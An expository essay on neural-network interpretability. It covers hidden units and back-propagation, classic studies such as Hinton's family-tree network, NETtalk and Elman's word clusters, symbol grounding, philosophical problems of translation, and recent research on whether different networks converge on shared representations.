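# Can People Read the Concepts That Neural Networks Form? Hidden Units, Machine-Made Symbols and Their Interpretation

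## What is a hidden unit, and what does it mean to read one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple processing elements called units. People choose the input, and during training they usually supply the output they want as well. Nobody chooses the values of the units in between. The network uses these inner values to do things like recognise a face or continue a sentence, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what they stand for.

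In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) set two encodings of the same sentence side by side, which shows why a network's numbers are hard to read. One is a linguist's tree, with words at the ends of its branches. The other, from a neural network, is a row of about fifty decimal numbers in which no word or grammatical part is visible. Neural networks now lead in language, mathematics and programming, but McCoy and colleagues describe the internal mechanisms behind this performance as poorly understood. People first tried to read such numbers in the 1980s, when some networks were small enough for one person to inspect the important weights by eye.

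### From input to output

The simplest kind of network has its units in layers: input units at the bottom, output units at the top, and one or more layers between them. Units in one layer connect to units in the next, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly the lower unit pushes the upper one up or down. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, give the arithmetic. To find the value of unit j, the program multiplies the value y of every unit below it by the weight w on the connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias:

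xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ wⱼᵢ + bias

It then squeezes this total into the range between 0 and 1:

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

Suppose three lower units have the values 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the bias is −1. The total is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the unit's value is about 0.82. With a total of −5 it would be close to 0. The program calculates every unit in a layer this way, then moves up to the next layer, and stops at the output.

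A hidden unit (or neuron) is a unit between a network's input and output. Its value on a given input is its activation. The activation vector for that input is the list of activations at one place in the network, usually one layer. For example, a layer of six hidden units gives a list of six numbers for each input.

### Where the weights come from

Training starts from small random weights. The programmers have a set of cases for which they know the right output, and the program runs through them and adds up the squared differences between the output values y and the desired values d:

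E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Back-propagation, the method in the paper by Rumelhart and colleagues, computes for every weight how E would change if that weight grew slightly, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. For an output unit the calculation is direct, because the desired value is there to compare with. A hidden unit has no desired value. Its share of the error comes from the units it feeds:

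∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ (∂E/∂xⱼ) wⱼᵢ

For each unit j in the layer above a hidden unit, the program works out how sensitive the error is to j's total input and multiplies that by the weight linking the two units. It then sums the results. Repeating this one layer at a time, from the top down, gives a correction for every weight in the network.

Nobody assigns the hidden units a meaning, because the task fixes only what the input and output units should be. Training has to settle when each hidden unit is active, which, as Rumelhart and colleagues put it, "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". Some earlier networks had intermediate units, but people had set their incoming connections by hand. Random starting weights also allow hidden units to take on different roles, since two units in the same layer with identical connections and starting weights would always receive identical corrections.

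One of the examples in the 1986 paper is so small that a reader can work out everything its hidden units do. The input is a row of six units, each on or off, and the output unit should come on only if the row reads the same from either end. The network has two hidden units and was trained for 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows. In each hidden unit, the weights from mirror positions came out equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancel to zero. A negative bias then keeps both hidden units off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensures that no asymmetrical row cancels to zero. Reading a hidden unit in the full sense means working out, as here, which inputs make it active and how the units above use it, and explaining both in terms that another person can apply.

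### One unit per thing, or a pattern across many

Most units are hard to explain this completely, and describing what people have found requires a few more terms. A representation is a pattern of activation that reliably tracks something about the input and that the network uses in later computation. A pattern that tracks something no later layer uses is not a representation. A concept is a way of grouping cases, whether or not a human language has a word for it.

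The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and acknowledge that it is easy to understand, because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. This helps the network generalize. For example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. With one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla unit, unless the designer adds another mechanism. If the two animals are similar patterns over the same units, a change to what the network stores about chimpanzees automatically affects gorillas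 as well.

A network is easier to read when a local unit stands for a concept than when a pattern across many units does, because a reader can attach a name to that unit. But Hinton and colleagues warn that even with local units, the feeling of understanding a network one has wired up by hand can be an illusion if the network's behavior depends on many units interacting.

Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, points out that whether a code is local or distributed depends on the language used to describe it. If a network spreads its representation of chimpanzees over twenty units, the code is distributed relative to English, which has a single word for them. But one could invent a vocabulary with one term for whatever each unit responds to, and the same network would have a local code relative to that vocabulary. A unit that looks like a jumble when described in English may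 therefore have a simple description in another vocabulary.

Such a unit would be an example of a machine-formed symbol: a reusable internal code or invented message that a system developed through training and people did not give it. In *Intrinsic Representation*, Larson built a small system in which a simulated eye and arm explored a world of coloured blocks. The program grouped their sensor readings by similarity, without being told which belonged together. Tags such as "Red Block" were attached only after the groups had formed.

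### The family-tree network

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) is the best-known demonstration that hidden units can come to represent recognisable concepts. Hinton drew up an English and an Italian family tree, each with twelve people and the same shape. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) connect the people, and 104 combinations of a person and a relation have an answer across both trees. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", the network should switch on the output units for Colin's two aunts.

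The input layer has 24 units for the first person and 12 for the relation, with one unit on in each group. The person units feed six hidden units, and the relation units feed another six. Both groups of hidden units feed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person. Hinton chose this local input code to make the task hard. It makes every pair of people equally dissimilar, so the input doesn't indicate that Colin is young or that Roberto is Italian. With only six hidden units for 24 people, the network also can't use a separate unit for each person, so it has to represent each one as a pattern of activity across the six.

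Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 cases for 1,500 sweeps, after which it got all 100 right. He then looked at the weights from the person units to their six hidden units. These weights are unusually informative because the input is local. Only one person unit is on at a time, with the value 1, so a hidden unit's total input is the weight from that person plus the bias. The 24 weights into a unit therefore show how it responds to each person in the two families.

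Unit 1 separates the English from the Italians. Going through such tables in a later lecture, *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton points out that the weights from all the English people are positive and those from all the Italians are negative. Unit 2 encodes generation, with large positive weights from the grandparents, large negative weights from the grandchildren and weights near zero from the people between. Unit 6 encodes the branch of the family, with negative weights from Andrew, Christine, James, Jennifer and Charles, who make up the right-hand side of the English tree. Neither the input nor the training cases specified nationality, generation or branch.

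These properties help because the layers above can combine them. If the first person belongs to generation three and the relation is to someone one generation up, the answer must belong to generation two. The central layer can apply such a rule to dozens of cases, whereas a list of facts would need an entry for each.

None of the six units for people codes sex, which is probably the first thing a person would note about someone in a family tree. Hinton explains that the first person's sex was useless for the task, because each of the twelve relation words already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman, whoever's aunt she is). One of the six units for relations only predicts the sex of the answer. Hinton remarks that a relation such as "spouse" would have created more pressure to code the first person's sex. The network formed concepts that helped it answer this set of questions,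 so they match the obvious human concepts only to the extent that the questions call for those.

Two pieces of evidence indicate that the network used what Hinton read from its hidden units. First, Hinton trained it with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by 0.2% after each change, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. A large weight in the finished network is therefore a sign of use. Second, the network did well on the four cases held back from training. It got all four right in one run and three in another run that started from different random weights. Direct association between a person and an answer would have failed here, because in training the person in each of these cases had appeared only with other answers. Four test cases are few, but success on them is hard to explain unless the hidden units had captured something about the structure of the families.

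### Reading by clusters

Few networks can be inspected this directly. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network trained to turn spelling into speech sounds. Its 203 input units represent seven letters at a time, and its 26 output units give the sound of the middle letter. Between them are 80 hidden units, and the network has 18,629 weights in all.

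On a typical input, about a fifth of the hidden units were strongly active. A few had a clear role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied whole activation vectors instead of single units. They listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, and for each pairing they averaged each of the 80 hidden units' activations over the training words. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. A clustering program then built a tree by joining the nearest points into groups and those groups into larger ones.

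The topmost split in the tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Below it, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by similarity of sound. The result is a little less surprising than Hinton's because the researchers had described the target sounds by articulatory features, including a "vowel height" that applies to vowels. The target outputs therefore already contained the distinction, even if the input letters did not.

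Sejnowski and Rosenberg also repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and the researchers could not match units in one network with units that had the same function in another. A reader who had catalogued one network's units would therefore have had to start again with the next. Yet the arrangement of the patterns, as shown in the trees, was the same in all three networks apart from details.

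Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, applied the same method to a network whose only input was a sequence of words. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, and Elman joined them into one stream with no breaks. Each word was coded as a string of 31 digits with a single 1, so the code carried no information about the word's meaning or part of speech. The network had to predict the next word. It had 150 hidden units and another 150 units that served as memory by holding a copy of the hidden activations from the previous step.

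After six training passes through the stream, Elman averaged the hidden activation vectors for each word and clustered the 29 averages. Verbs and nouns formed separate clusters. The verbs were grouped by whether they take an object. The nouns were divided into animate and inanimate, with humans separate from animals and with groups for food and breakable things. Elman then put an invented word, "zog", wherever "man" could occur and ran the new sentences through the network without further training, and "zog" took the position that "man" had held in the clustering.

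Elman reports a possible flaw in this analysis in a footnote. The researcher Tony Plate had pointed out that a hidden vector depends heavily on the preceding words, and that words of one class tend to follow the same words, so averaging could make nouns look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman ran the check Plate had asked for, clustering all of the roughly 27,000 individual vectors, one for each occurrence of a word. He found the same tree, with no occurrence on the wrong word's branch. He reports no such analysis of an untrained network, which would have addressed this concern more directly.

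A second caution is that the names on the branches may reflect what people know rather than what the network learned. One of Elman's groups of nouns is labeled "large animals". In the program that generated the sentences, the corresponding class is one of aggressive nouns, such as "dragon" and "monster", which appear in sentences about breaking things and eating people. None of the sentences mention size. The network grouped these words because they occur with the same verbs, and a human reader added "large" from knowledge of dragons. Elman is clear that the network has no information that would connect its categories to the world.

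### What made these networks readable

All three networks were small, and the family-tree network was small on purpose. In the lecture, Hinton explains that he decided by hand where to put the narrow layers, to force the network to form interesting representations. A study of Elman's type of network, co-written by McClelland, shows how much size can affect whether people can read the hidden units. When a network with the minimum number of hidden units was trained on strings from a simple artificial grammar, it developed patterns that a reader could match to the states of the grammar. But a network can process the grammar perfectly without developing such patterns, so good performance doesn't show that people can read its hidden units.

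Weight decay also helped, and Hinton introduced it specifically to make the weights easier to interpret. The network reached negligible error in 573 sweeps without it, but the weights in the published figures come from the full 1,500 sweeps with decay. Decay can also mislead a reader, because it sometimes splits one job between two units with near-identical weights of half the size, so six units may not represent six concepts. In larger networks, checking weights one by one quickly becomes impractical. With NETtalk's 80 hidden units, the researchers were already reading patterns instead, and later networks add the complication of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

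These researchers also knew in advance which categories to look for. Hinton drew the family trees, so he could recognise generation and branch. Phoneticians had separated vowels from consonants long before NETtalk, and Elman had written the word classes into the program that produced the sentences. In each case the researcher compared the hidden units with the known categories and found a match. If training had produced a useful way of sorting that matched none of them, the same methods would have shown an odd pattern of weights or an unlabelled cluster without revealing what it represented.

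### Located, named, learnable

It helps, then, to separate three grades of readability, all of which the family-tree network can illustrate.

A representation is located when someone can find it and measure it. Hinton suggests doing this by stating the set of people for whom the unit is active, which avoids the question of whether the network "really understands" what "old" means. Any unit has such a set, or at least a ranking of the 24 people by how strongly they activate it, which its weights determine. Units 3, 4 and 5 are located in this sense. Hinton's paper shows their weights but doesn't describe what any of them codes.

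A representation is named when existing words describe it. "English or Italian" describes unit 1, and "generation" describes unit 2 if we add that the middle generation gets an intermediate activation. These names are useful because someone who has never seen the weights can use them to predict a unit's response to a given person.

A representation is learnable when a person can acquire it through practice, with or without a word for it. Suppose unit 4 sorted the families in a way that English has no term for. According to Hinton, most of the units other than unit 1 ignore nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position get nearly the same activation. Hinton did not run this test, but one could show a volunteer the unit's activations for the twelve English people, then ask for a guess about each of the Italians. Since the names would not help, the volunteer would have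 to sort people by their place in the tree, as the unit does, to do well, and could perhaps do so without being able to explain how.

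## Can symbols formed from a system's own experience differ from human symbols?

Hinton supplied the words "English" and "generation" to describe the family-tree network. The network had only weights and activations, and it would have answered its questions just as well if nobody had looked at them. This raises the questions of what connects a symbol inside a machine to the thing it stands for, and whether that connection requires a human reader. If it doesn't, a machine could have its own symbols, and they might differ from ours.

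### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed this question in 1990 about AI programs that store knowledge as symbols and manipulate them by rules. He called it the symbol grounding problem. Larson gives the example of a program that might record that a chair belongs to the category "furniture" and has the texture "wooden". But inside the program, "furniture" and "wooden" are also labels, and following them leads only to more labels.

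Harnad compares this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Codebreakers can sometimes decipher an ancient script from the symbols alone because they already know another language and a good deal about the world. Someone learning Chinese this way as a first language would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thinks a program made only of symbols is in the same position. He argues that its symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning because people read them, so their meanings are "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

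His proposed solution starts from the senses and uses two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. Iconic representations are internal copies of what reaches the sense organs, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. They let a system tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. They don't let it recognise either as a horse, because there are endlessly many such shapes and they blend into one another. Recognition needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever the system might confuse with them. The name "horse" attaches to this filtered representation. Other names can then be connected to the senses through names like this one. A system that has learned "horse" and "stripes" could recognise a zebra it has never seen from the description "horse with stripes".

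Harnad suggested neural networks as a way to find the right features. A network would receive the icons with feedback on their names and adjust its weights until it named them correctly. Harnad wanted to explain human cognition, so his scheme uses names that people already use, but it would work with any feedback. A learner keeps whatever features separate the cases it has had to tell apart, and these can change. For example, a shiny yellow look is enough to pick out gold until the learner comes across fool's gold. A learner that met different look-alikes, or whose feedback grouped things differently, would form different categories, and they would be as well grounded as ours.

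### Symbols from an eye and an arm

Larson's 2003 master's thesis at MIT describes a system that groups readings from a simulated eye and arm before it gets any names for the groups. The eye is a small window that moves over a flat scene with a red, a blue and a green block, and the arm has a gripper. At each moment, the eye and arm each produce a list of numbers. The eye's list gives its horizontal and vertical position and the red, green and blue values of each pixel in the window. The arm's list gives how far it extends in each direction, how wide the grip is, and the readings of six touch sensors.

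Each list goes to its own self-organising map, a grid of cells that each store a list of the same length. When a reading x arrives, the program finds the cell whose stored list m is closest to it. It then moves that cell and its neighbours on the grid a fraction α of the way towards the reading:

m ← m + α(x − m)

As this repeats, similar readings come to occupy neighbouring cells. Each map starts with four cells and gains a row or column next to the cell that fits its readings worst. Once the maps fit their data well enough, a clustering program groups similar cells. A counter then records how often a cluster in one map is active at the same time as a cluster in the other map or a tag.

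In Larson's first experiment, the arm went to each block, gripped it and moved it around while the eye watched, and a tag for the block was switched on. In the eye's map, each tag had a different cluster as its best match. In the arm's map, the blue and green tags shared a best match, a cluster that was active 63 times with the blue tag and 100 times with the green one. Larson identifies this cluster as the state in which the arm is gripping something. The arm has no colour sensors, so its readings are much the same when it grips a blue block as when it grips a green one. The red block had its own best match, and weaker matches separated blue from green, probably because the blocks stood in different places. But the arm's most prominent category for two of the three blocks was "holding something", which none of the tags stood for.

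Larson's second experiment used no words. He fixed the eye on the gripper and moved the two together to random points in an empty scene, so that clusters of eye positions became associated with clusters of arm positions. Afterwards, whenever the eye looked somewhere, the program found the arm cluster that had most often been active with the current eye cluster and drove the arm to the average position stored there. The clusters in each map thus served as symbols for those in the other, but they were coarse. One eye cluster was linked to twenty arm clusters, the strongest with 152 joint activations and the next with 140. Because the program chose the strongest link, the arm went to the same place wherever the eye looked within that region.

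Larson argues that a symbol can be meaningful to a system without being meaningful to us, and he calls this internal semantics. On his account, the meaning of a change in a system's state is its effect on what the system does next. An amoeba swims towards sugar because molecules in it detect the sugar and set off movement. The sugar's meaning to the amoeba is that chain of events, whether or not anyone understands it. This is close to the requirement that a representation must affect later computation. It also explains why Larson thinks a working system's internal symbols could be hard for its own designers to interpret.

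The thesis demonstrates that categories can form before names, but it is much weaker evidence that such categories can be strange to us. Larson chose the sensors, scripted the arm's movements and set how finely the maps should divide their data. The scene contained three blocks, and nothing in it rewarded the system for sorting them one way or another. A category like "holding something" is also easy to describe in English.

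### From experience to categories

Larson's arm and Harnad's scheme both suggest that the categories a system forms depend on what it senses, what it does and what brings it reward. A neural network differs from a person in all three, so its categories can differ from a person's.

The family-tree network supports the claim that categories depend on these things, since it formed no unit for the sex of the first person, which never helped it answer a question. People are a harder test because they share eyes, bodies and a physical world. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites two differences between human languages. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers can say "blue" for both. English and Korean also differ in how their words combine the path, manner and cause of a movement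 with the final position of the object. People will correct a Russian child who calls a navy coat *goluboy*, but not an English child who calls it "blue", so the two children get different feedback about the same coat.

These are differences between words, though, and Pierucci and colleagues point out that having a word for something is different from having a representation of it. English speakers can see that the sky is lighter than a navy coat, and they can learn what *goluboy* means in a minute. The languages therefore show that communities in the same world can sort it differently, but not that members of one community are unable to represent the other's categories.

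The claim that networks have different experience from people is easier to support. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text, and usually trained further to act as an assistant by giving answers that its trainers prefer. It receives strings of text and has no body. A network that classifies photographs is trained on grids of pixels, each with a label.

The conclusion isn't certain, since different experiences might still lead to the same categories. But there is some direct evidence that models and people can sort the same cases differently. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and has to work out the rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares 2,456 rules that people wrote with about 900 from three AI models. The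 researchers counted how many rules contained a word from a list about objects, and how many contained one from a list about the grid itself. The models' rules often concerned single cells, rows or columns, whereas people were considerably more likely to use the abstractions that the puzzles were designed around. A rule about cells can still produce the right grid, so a correct answer doesn't show that the solver used the intended concept. Only about 7% of people's correct answers came from an unintended or incorrect rule. The models date from 2025, and later ones may choose rules differently.

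### Concepts that nobody could translate

One objection is that this conclusion can't be taken very far, because we could never recognise a truly foreign concept. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this argument about human languages in 1974. To treat someone's noises as speech, we have to work out both what they mean and what the speaker believes, and we can only do both at once by assuming that the speaker is right about most things by our own standards. If we succeed, we have a translation, but if we fail completely, we have no reason to think that the noises were a language, and so no reason to think that the speaker has concepts. Davidson allowed that speakers can differ on particular points, but argued that we can identify those differences only if we agree about much else.

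The argument from experience does not require translation to fail completely. *Goluboy* is a different category from "blue", but "lighter blue" translates it well enough. Larson's "holding something" differs from the tags he supplied, but it is also easy to put into English. So even if Davidson is right, most of the ways a network's categories might differ from ours remain possible.

Researchers also have evidence about networks that they wouldn't have about Davidson's foreign speaker, because they can record every activation, alter it and see what changes in the output. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation by experiment from saying what it means. Coordinates or a repeatable procedure are enough to refer to a representation, so people can locate and study it before anyone can name its content.

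Someone who agrees with Davidson could reply that a pattern with measurable effects is only a regularity in a machine, not yet a concept. The strength of this reply depends on what "concept" means. If a concept is a way of sorting cases, a located pattern qualifies as soon as we can measure which cases it sorts together. If a concept must also play a part in beliefs that we can attribute to a thinker, the pattern doesn't qualify until we have a translation of it. I see no experiment that could decide between these two uses of the word. Whether trained networks contain patterns that no human description fits is a further question, which Pierucci and colleagues approach partly by comparing the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions.

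W. V. Quine, another philosopher, raised a different problem with translation: the same evidence can fit too many translations. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "part of a rabbit" or "a moment in a rabbit's life", and whenever one of these is present, the others are too. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state the problem for AI systems, where two models can make exactly the same predictions about everything they observe and still have completely different internal variables.

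Elman's label "large animals" is a small example of this difficulty, because "things that break and eat other things" fits the same nouns at least as well. Testing the network on new words can rule out some labels. For example, if the network grouped a mouse that breaks things with these nouns, "large" would be wrong. But further tests will usually leave more than one candidate. A successful label is therefore evidence that our concept and the network's agree on the cases tested so far, which is weaker than evidence that they are the same concept.

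### Human experience at second hand

Language models seem to give a more specific reason to doubt the claim about different experience, because they learn about the world only from what people wrote. People had already sorted the world into categories such as chairs, debts and insults before they wrote about it, so a network that predicts their sentences well has to track those categories.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text place colour words at distances from one another that closely match the distances people perceive between the colours.

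The agreement between models and people seems to be weaker for abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models a task that psychologists had already given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", each model listed four related properties or situations. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and bodily experience, inner states and emotions, social matters, and word association. This gave each word a profile, such as half emotion and half association, and they measured how closely the models' profiles tracked people's across all the words. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best model scored about 0.37. They estimate that two groups of people would score about 0.97 with each other.

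The models gave far more word associations than people did and far fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and a different set of categories, the best score was about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between people. The first experiment had used a translated word list from a German study, and the second makes it less likely that this list explains the first result. An AI model sorted the answers, but when people re-sorted the answers of three leading models, the scores changed by only about 0.01.

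A follow-up test makes the result harder to interpret. The same models rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to colour, emotion or morality. The best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between people, and larger models scored higher. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover the human dimensions when asked about them, but don't use them in the same way when they answer freely. The experiments also measure what models write, which assistant training may change without changing the models' internal categories.

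Figurative language shows a similar gap. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), agreement between models and people on sarcasm and Gen Z slang rose to correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 after the researchers revised the instructions, but people still agreed more with each other.

Learning from human text brings a network's categories closer to human ones, but differences remain, and they appear where we would expect them if people's bodies and feelings affect how they sort things. The doubt about second-hand experience also applies only to networks that learn from human writing. Larson's system used no text, and a network trained on sensor readings or protein structures learns mostly from data that no person wrote.

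### Whether the world fixes the categories

The most serious challenge to the argument is the view that even learners with very different experience, such as people and neural networks, will end up with much the same categories, because some ways of dividing up the world are better than others for any creature or machine that has to predict it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* summarizes it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

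Temperature is a good example. The exact positions and speeds of the molecules at one end of a tank of gas are almost no help in predicting what happens at the other end. The temperature does help, and one can measure it anywhere in the tank. Wentworth and Lorell turn this into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with their own hidden variable. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable can be computed from Bob's, whatever his is.

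Her variable Λ has to meet two conditions. One is that it accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is that either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

If X₁ and X₂ are two separate portions of the gas, temperature meets both conditions. Bob's variable, like Alice's, must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes the temperature, since it can be worked out from either portion, so Bob's variable must contain it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. If Alice's variable can't be worked out from X₁ alone, Bob's variable may then lack it.

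A biased coin illustrates the limit of this guarantee. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each a batch of a thousand flips of the same coin. Either batch will almost certainly reveal whether the coin favours heads, so any agent who explains the flips must have that information in some form. Neither batch reveals the exact bias. If one agent's concept is "a coin that lands heads 61.3% of the time", another agent's variable is not guaranteed to contain that figure, even though both agents predict the same flips. To apply to anything real, the result must survive small errors in both conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell show that it does.

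This gives a partial answer to Quine. For some categories, two agents who agree on the evidence must also share the category. But the theorem assumes that the agents agree about some common set of observations and how to divide it up, while the argument from experience starts from systems that observe different things. The theorem also guarantees only that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's. That information might be scattered across a complicated variable, and Bob might never use it as a category. And many human concepts may not resemble temperature. How people understand justice probably depends on their social instincts and history as well as on the cases they are judging, so the guarantee would apply only if the shared evidence included those instincts and that history.

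### Measuring whether two networks agree

The theorem doesn't establish which categories real networks share, so researchers have compared the networks directly. Matching activation vectors number by number would be meaningless, because the twelfth unit in one network has no particular relation to the twelfth unit in another, as with the three versions of NETtalk. Modern methods therefore compare how the vectors in each network are arranged relative to one another, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

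The researchers first choose a set of items, such as words for animals, and feed them to both networks. Within each network they compute the similarity of every pair of items by multiplying the two activation vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

This gives one table of similarities per network, and the tables can be compared even if the networks have different numbers of units. Some measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), score how well the two tables match as a whole. Others use only each item's k most similar items in each network. They calculate the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common, then average it over all items. With k = 3, if the nearest neighbours of "dog" are "cat", "wolf" and "fox" in one network and "cat", "wolf" and "horse" in the other, "dog" scores two thirds. Researchers can also compare a network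 that processes pictures with one that processes text, by giving the pictures to one and their captions to the other.

Huh and colleagues used the neighbour measure to compare 78 networks for processing images. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks had representations similar to one another, while the weaker ones varied more. They then used the same measure to compare image networks with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image networks' arrangement of the pictures. This happened even when neither kind of network had been trained on the other's data, although image networks trained with captions matched the language models better.

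From these results and others in the literature, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks infer the same world from both. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

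They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose that a network learns to represent observations so that the similarity of two of them reflects how much more often they occur close together than chance would predict:

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

If a camera and a writer each record every event without losing or merging any, two events will occur together equally often in the pictures and in the text, so the two networks will learn the same similarities. The proof assumes that nothing is lost, which rules out the difference in senses that the argument from experience starts from. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, asking whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse and how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They expect networks with different information to align only as far as that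 information overlaps. In a test of this, longer and more detailed captions gave a better match with the pictures.

Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who has advised three of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis, objects in the Quanta article that Wikipedia's pictures and captions are meant to contain similar information. Most data isn't like that, so the match might be much worse on other datasets. Even on Wikipedia, the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

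### Correcting for the size of the networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measure it. When a layer has many units compared with the number of test items, CKA gives a score well above zero even for unrelated networks, so wider layers get higher scores. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, and therefore more chances of a high score. More capable networks are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if their representations weren't becoming more alike.

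The correction they propose is simple. They keep the pictures in order and shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. Repeating the shuffle many times shows what chance scores look like, and they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of them exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

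(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. When the reported figure is the best match among many pairs of layers, they also take the best match in each shuffled version, so that the threshold allows for the search.

They applied this to 204 pairings of an image network with a language model. Before the correction, the CKA score rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with size. Other measures of the overall arrangement lost their trend too. The neighbour measure hardly changed, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Its chance level is already very low, since with 1,024 items and ten neighbours, two unrelated layers of any width would share about 1% of their neighbours.

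Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart items are or how they are arranged overall. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. The trend that Huh and colleagues reported still holds, because their main comparison used neighbours, but the evidence no longer supports the idea that large networks are approaching one complete common picture of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes from this that agreement on local structure useful for particular tasks doesn't justify claims about a single underlying reality.

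Networks that receive pixels and networks that receive words put some of the same things close together. This counts against the more extreme forms of the argument from experience, because it would be surprising if experience determined everything. But the networks could still have quite different categories, because knowing which things are close together doesn't tell us where the boundaries between categories are. A Russian speaker and an English speaker could agree about which shades of blue are closest to which, and they would still divide the range at different points.

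### Agreement among machines and agreement with people

Even if two networks formed identical symbols, that wouldn't show that either network's symbols match ours. Pierucci and colleagues make this point about convergence in general, arguing that two systems could independently arrive at the same distinction and people might still have no adequate description for it.

Networks may also agree for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world. Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs and text that people produced, on subjects and at scales that interest people, and many have similar designs. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to build systems that perform and reason as people do, and favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Networks might therefore converge on human-like representations even if quite different ones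 would work. They expect less convergence among systems built for a single purpose, such as predicting protein structures, because these can rely on shortcuts that don't help elsewhere.

Today's networks are more likely to resemble us because human data and human goals shape them. For vision, Huh and colleagues cite evidence of this resemblance from studies in which networks' representations align with brain activity, and from others in which networks' ratings of image similarity are close to people's. A network that learned mainly from other sources would lack this human influence, so the resemblance we find now is a poor guide to the representations it would form.

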